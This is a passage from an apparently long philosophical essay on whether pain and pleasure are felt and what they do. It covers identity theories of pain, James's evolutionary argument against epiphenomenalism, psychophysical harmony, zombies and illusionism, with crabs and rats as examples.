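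Williams studies functional valence and leaves open whether it is felt, so two people who disagree about whether crabs feel anything can still agree on the result of an experiment. But he says functional valence isn't enough for sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think sentience gives a creature interests that we ought to consider. Someone deciding whether to drop a live crab into boiling water therefore still needs to know whether it is sentient.

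Kolodny and colleagues identify pain with the process by which competing plans pay for control of the body. They compare this with a claim they quote from Van de Cruys, that valence "is those dynamics", meaning the changes in prediction error themselves and not something added to them.

Identity claims have advantages over causal claims. If pain is a certain brain process, then pain does everything that process does, and nobody has to explain how the process produces pain. But Van de Cruys also writes that falling prediction errors seem to cause good feelings, which leaves open why they cause pleasure rather than an itch or nothing at all.

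But the claim that pain is identical to a particular brain process needs support. We accept that water is H₂O because facts about the molecule explain why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt. The proposed process might explain why someone holds on to a hot pot, but it doesn't explain why holding the pot hurts. The experimental evidence would also look the same if the process caused the pain rather than being identical to it. A rival claim identifies pain with a rise in prediction error, and both claims can be true only if the two processes turn out to be the same.

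Kolodny and colleagues defend the identity by appealing to a theory in which all feeling is the shape of the paths a system's activity takes from state to state. These paths must belong to the system itself, not just to an outsider's interpretation of it. This moves the question to a different process, because we can still ask why paths of that shape feel like anything. They acknowledge that theories based on prediction error must also equate the feeling with whatever explains it.

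Pain could be identical to the payment even if there is no reason why it is. There is no reason why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but we have good reasons to believe that he was. We don't yet have such reasons to believe that pain is the payment.

### An animal that enjoyed drowning

*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* lists three ways in which feeling might relate to natural selection. The paper allows that feeling may be an adaptation, an inseparable part of something else that is an adaptation, or a useless by-product. Epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have no effects, choose the by-product. In 1890 the psychologist William James argued that the usefulness of our feelings shows they are wrong. His argument has four premises:

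1. Harmful things mostly feel bad, and beneficial things mostly feel good.
2. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have produced this match.
3. Without natural selection, the match would be an enormous coincidence.
4. We shouldn't accept an enormous coincidence when a better explanation is available.

James concluded that feelings affect what animals do.

Plenty of evidence suggests that beneficial things tend to feel good and harmful things tend to feel bad. James listed suffocation, starvation, burns, wounds and poisoning among the harmful things that feel bad, and eating when hungry and resting when tired among the beneficial things that feel good. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, extend his list to company and isolation. They report that animals of many species prefer bodily pain to the pain of separation from others. There are exceptions,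 such as the pleasure of eating too much sugar, but James's argument requires only a strong tendency.

The premise about natural selection also looks secure. Selection favours animals for what they do, so if feelings do nothing, an animal that loved being burnt would pull away from a fire as fast as one that hated it. James asked why, in that case, burning shouldn't give "thrills of delight".

The size of the coincidence is harder to judge. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (Zietsch, 2024) gives a rough illustration with thirteen situations, including hunger, looking over a cliff edge, sexual rejection and being safe and dry on a stormy night. If each were equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance of all thirteen feelings matching the situations' effects on fitness would be (1/3)¹³, or 1 in 1,594,323. But this calculation assumes that the thirteen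 feelings are independent. If instead one type of brain state handles everything an animal should avoid and another handles everything it should seek, only two feelings have to match, and the chance is 1 in 9. The match would still need explaining, but it would be much less surprising.

Epiphenomenalists can reply that useless traits often persist because they come with useful ones. Zietsch gives the example of men's nipples, which are by-products of women's. Similarly, the brain processes that protect an animal might produce feelings that have no effects. This explains how useless feelings could evolve, but not why the feelings that accompany injury are unpleasant.

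A stronger reply is that James's own view needs the same luck. The philosopher William Robinson made this point in 2007 and Joseph Corabi made it again in 2014, as Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, note. If feelings do affect behaviour, natural selection will favour whichever feeling makes an animal pull away from fire. But selection doesn't determine which feeling has that effect:

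| | How a burn feels | What the feeling makes the animal do | Does the animal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary animal | Painful | Pull away | Yes |
| Animal that seeks delight | Delightful | Stay in the fire | No |
| Animal that flees delight | Delightful | Pull away | Yes |

James considered only animals that seek what they enjoy. He imagined one that liked suffocation enough to put its head under water, and said it would "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes". He assumed that pleasure makes an animal want more of whatever causes it. Without that assumption, an animal that avoids what it enjoys does just as well as an ordinary one, and it is only luck that we aren't like it.

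*Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* (Wright, 2024) defends James against Robinson. But James's defenders have to explain why delight couldn't make an animal flee, even though that is a natural assumption.

Robinson has also suggested an epiphenomenalist explanation of the match, which Zietsch describes. In this account, "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling results from the reward-system activity that keeps an animal doing something. Natural selection has tied that activity to things like food and sex, so pleasure accompanies beneficial things by definition. Zietsch sets this aside because he uses "pleasure" for a way of feeling, whatever effects the brain activity has. That seems right, because if eating felt to some creature the way a burn feels to us, the feeling would still be unpleasant even if we called it "pleasure".

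Even if James was right, he showed only that feelings have effects. In *Consciousness and its hard problems*, Lacalli (2023) separates the question of why there is any experience from that of how experience came to control behaviour, and James's argument is about the second.

### Could pain make us seek it?

Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, tries to justify what James took for granted. She thinks an animal that flees delight is impossible, because pain, by feeling bad, makes whoever feels it try to avoid it. She supports this view in *Phenomenal Powers* by arguing that we can't conceive of pain having the opposite effect, that someone who feels pain can predict its effect without having observed it before, and that the badness of pain explains why we try to avoid it without a law of nature connecting the two.

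Mørch's main example is Maya, a girl who was born unable to feel pain. Doctors cure her, and soon afterwards she steps on a nail. Mørch argues that Maya would know at once, from this single pain, that she will always try to avoid the feeling. If so, natural selection can explain why eating doesn't hurt, because animals that felt pain when they ate would have tried to stop and would have left few descendants.

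One of Zietsch's objections is that we imagine Maya's pain together with a nail in her foot, and we have had a lifetime of pains that came with injuries, so we may be recoiling from the thought of the injury rather than from the pain itself. He also reports that he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and stops liking it only when he is about to damage the cheek. This example is much weaker if we separate the sensory side of pain from its unpleasantness, because Mørch can then say that a sensation Zietsch likes isn't unpleasant, and that only unpleasantness repels. But she would have to explain what unpleasantness is without mentioning avoidance, since otherwise it would be true by definition that people try to avoid it.

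Zietsch also imagines a mad scientist who rewires someone's brain so that pain makes the person try to do something other than avoid it. Pain and avoidance involve different parts of the brain, so nothing obvious rules this out, but Mørch has told him it is impossible.

Berridge's rat experiments come closest to a real test. Rats without dopamine still licked their lips at sugar but made no effort to get food. If they felt pleasure, it didn't make them seek more. Mørch could say that their pleasure still had the power to motivate them, but the loss of dopamine blocked its effect. The rats didn't flee from the sugar, so the results don't support the idea that pleasure could have had the opposite effect. They do suggest that the link between pleasure and pursuit depends on particular brain chemistry.

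Cutter and Crummett also distinguish pain's effects on the mind from its effects on the body. They grant that it is at least difficult to conceive of pain having very different effects on a person's other mental states, such as making her try to prolong it. But they find it easy to conceive of pain that moves particles in her brain in useless directions, or that puts out a candle on the other side of the world. If they are right, then even if pain always made a person try to get away, it would still be lucky that her legs moved when she tried.

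### Creatures that flee from delight

Cutter and Crummett think that everyone who believes in feelings faces a version of this puzzle. In a world where pleasure and pain were swapped, a cook whose brain worked exactly like ours would feel delight when she touched a hot stove, but she would still pull her hand away, swear, and tell her children never to touch it. She would be in agony while eating her favourite dish and still ask for more.

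Evolution can explain why her brain makes her protect her hand, but that explanation works equally well in her world and ours. When biologists explain why injuries hurt, they assume that the brain state that makes animals avoid things also feels bad. Cutter and Crummett don't object to this, because they don't think it is a biologist's job to explain the basic laws that connect brains with feelings. But they think that fortunate matches like this one, which they call "psychophysical harmony", do need an explanation.

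What people say about their feelings also matches those feelings. The reversed cook, by contrast, says "That was awful" about an experience that was wonderful. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. Before printing "HIGH", one always crunches and the other always makes a high-pitched noise. A shared cause inside each machine could explain why its sounds and words go together, but not why the second machine's words are true of its sounds. We resemble the second machine when we call a pain bad and it is bad.

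One answer is that a feeling is bad only because it makes us avoid things. In that case, the cook's burn would be bad for her however delightful it seemed, and there would be no mismatch. Cutter and Crummett reply by imagining a mind without a body that has exactly the experience of someone being tortured for an hour. It can't flinch or run, yet its experience is surely terrible. This reply is persuasive if such a mind is possible, but someone who thinks pain consists in its effects on behaviour will doubt that it is.

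Cutter and Crummett's answer is that God, or some tendency towards value built into the universe, arranged the harmony. They illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose someone thinks atheism is ten times as probable as theism, and that harmony is 50 times as likely under theism as under atheism. She should multiply 1/10 by 50 and conclude that theism is five times as probable as atheism. The philosopher Adam Pautz, who also finds the harmony deeply puzzling, is unconvinced. He asks why we shouldn't equally infer a God who loves suffering, given how much of it there is. His question is particularly hard to answer here because the harmony makes burns agonising as well as meals pleasant.

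### Does the puzzle trouble physicalists?

Cutter and Crummett first present their argument with the assumption that feelings are something beyond the physical. Physicalists deny this, so they might seem to escape the argument. If pain simply is the state that makes animals avoid harm, then pain and avoidance must occur together, and the reversed cook is impossible.

Cutter and Crummett agree that this identity would explain the harmony, but they object that physicalism gave us no reason to expect it. Physicalism in general implies only that pain is some physical state, and for all we knew in advance, that state might have been one that makes animals approach things. Zietsch makes the same objection to the theory that feelings are brain states.

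This problem is more serious for some physicalists than for others. Many accept that we can imagine creatures like the reversed cook, even if there could never be one. They pick out pain by how it feels and leave it to science to discover which physical state it is. Once they have identified pain with the right state, they can explain the harmony, but they couldn't have predicted it, and they still need a reason to accept that identity over others. Other physicalists think that pain's role is part of what "pain" means, so the idea of a creature fleeing from delight is contradictory, like that of a married bachelor. Cutter and Crummett set this view aside in a footnote. It removes the puzzle, but its supporters have to deny that the story of the reversed cook makes sense, even though it seems to.

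Cutter and Crummett go further and treat harmony as evidence against physicalism. They imagine a visitor to an island who thinks the boulders there are too heavy for anyone to move. If she finds them in a neat circle, she should begin to suspect that someone was able to move them. In the same way, they think, someone who believed that even God couldn't change which states feel bad should become less sure on discovering the harmony. But in parts of the Arctic, repeated freezing and thawing sorts stones into rings without a builder. If an ordinary process could also produce the harmony, there would be less reason to infer a designer.

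Zietsch proposes that the process is learning. He thinks sensations start out neither good nor bad. Early in development, an animal learns to interpret a sensation as bad because it accompanies something harmful, much as a laboratory animal learns to avoid a red light that accompanies electric shocks. Natural selection has already settled which things the animal treats as harmful, so it is not by luck that sensations end up with the right valence.

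This account needs neither God nor special powers, but it has problems. Babies make faces at bitter and sweet tastes, which suggests that some reactions need little learning, if those faces reflect feelings at all. More importantly, Zietsch describes interpreting something as bad as a process that isn't itself conscious, then says that calling a sensation unpleasant just means that we interpret it as bad. This is another identity claim, and it doesn't explain why the interpretation feels awful instead of only making the baby turn away. Zietsch says from the start that he isn't trying to solve the hard problem.

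### Would a function refute zombies?

Fitch and colleagues think evolution gives us a reason to reject philosophical zombies. If feelings have even one function that nothing else performs, a creature without feelings couldn't perform it, and its behaviour would eventually differ from ours. Suppose only the painfulness of a burn makes people avoid the stove next time. A zombie might cry out convincingly when burned, but it would touch the hot stove again.

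This argument has to pass the replacement test too. Even if researchers showed that people learn to avoid stoves only when they feel the burn, someone who thinks zombies are possible could still imagine a creature in which an unfelt state produces the same learning. The two sides disagree about whether any unfelt state *could* do this, and Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could seem to beg the question against those who think zombies are possible.

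They also assume that if zombies are possible, feelings must have no effects. But a dualist can hold that feelings affect neurons in our world, and that in some other possible world something unfelt affects them in the same way. Even Mørch, who thinks that pain repels us by its nature, accepts that we can conceive of pain with no effects. Finding out what feelings do would therefore refute epiphenomenalism without showing that zombies are impossible.

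Fitch and colleagues add that disturbances of consciousness such as schizophrenia and dementia disrupt behaviour, which they take as evidence that consciousness has functions. This evidence is weak because these conditions change how the brain processes information as well as what the person experiences.

Fitch and colleagues have a better reason for resisting zombies, drawn from the history of biology. A few centuries ago, life seemed so mysterious that people attributed it to a divine spark or a vital force. Scientists then found that life was a collection of processes they could explain as mechanisms, and Fitch's group expects the same for consciousness. Chalmers had rejected this comparison in 1995. People who believed in a vital force doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, so showing how they do it removed the doubt. But we could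 explain everything pain does and still ask why it hurts.

Fitch and colleagues could answer that we are poor judges of what a finished science of pain would leave unexplained, since we have never seen one. This is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it doesn't show that zombies are impossible.

### What if only the conviction needs explaining?

Illusionists think that a finished science of pain would leave nothing unexplained. Zietsch counts Dennett, Humphrey and the philosopher Keith Frankish among them. Illusionists can accept that toothaches keep people awake and send them to the dentist, but they deny that a toothache also has a private quality that no account of the brain could explain. We still need to explain why people are so sure that it has one. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem of consciousness, and it is one of the "easy" problems because it concerns what people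 judge and say.

The assumption that physical events have complete physical causes gives illusionists a strong argument. Suppose a philosopher with toothache types "No brain process could explain how this feels." If every movement of her fingers has a complete physical cause, we can explain why she typed that sentence without mentioning any private quality. She would have typed it even if the quality didn't exist, so her typing it is poor evidence that it does. The same goes for whatever in her brain convinced her of it. Chalmers, who believes in the quality, admits that it can seem "something of a fortunate and optional extra". Illusionism also deals with the reversed cook, because she is an ordinary cook if there are no private qualities to swap.

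Someone who believes in the quality can reply that it helps to cause the conviction. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch reports that Chalmers thinks her view may be able to explain the conviction this way without making its truth a coincidence. The illusionist's argument would then fail, because an explanation of the typing that left out the feeling would be incomplete. But Mørch's explanation depends on her view of pain being right, and the objections to that view would still apply.

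Many people reject illusionism because an illusion of pain would still hurt. When a stick looks bent in water, we can separate how it looks from how it is, but someone with a toothache is complaining about how it seems. An illusionist can answer that "seems" refers to a judgement. The sufferer's brain represents her as being in a state with a terrible quality, and she can't help believing this and acting accordingly. On this view, no further inner hurting has to accompany the belief. Critics object that this leaves out the toothache, but illusionists regard the critics' certainty as another example of the kind of belief that needs explaining.

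Research on what pain does could help explain that certainty. Pain interrupts other thoughts, is hard to ignore, and can make a man get milk from the fridge even when he knows his mouth is unharmed. Such a state might well convince the person in it that it was awful in a way they couldn't describe. An illusionist can also accept Humphrey's idea that sensations made our ancestors matter to themselves, without believing in a private quality. A conviction can change how people behave, so natural selection could favour it.

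Illusionists have a harder time explaining why pain is bad for animals. A hermit crab presumably has no beliefs about the nature of pain, so an illusionist can't say that its pain is bad because the crab believes it is. The illusionist could say that the pain is bad because it drives the crab out of its shell, disrupts what it was doing and makes it settle for a worse shell. But Williams would count those effects as functional valence, and they probably wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know whether the crab was suffering.
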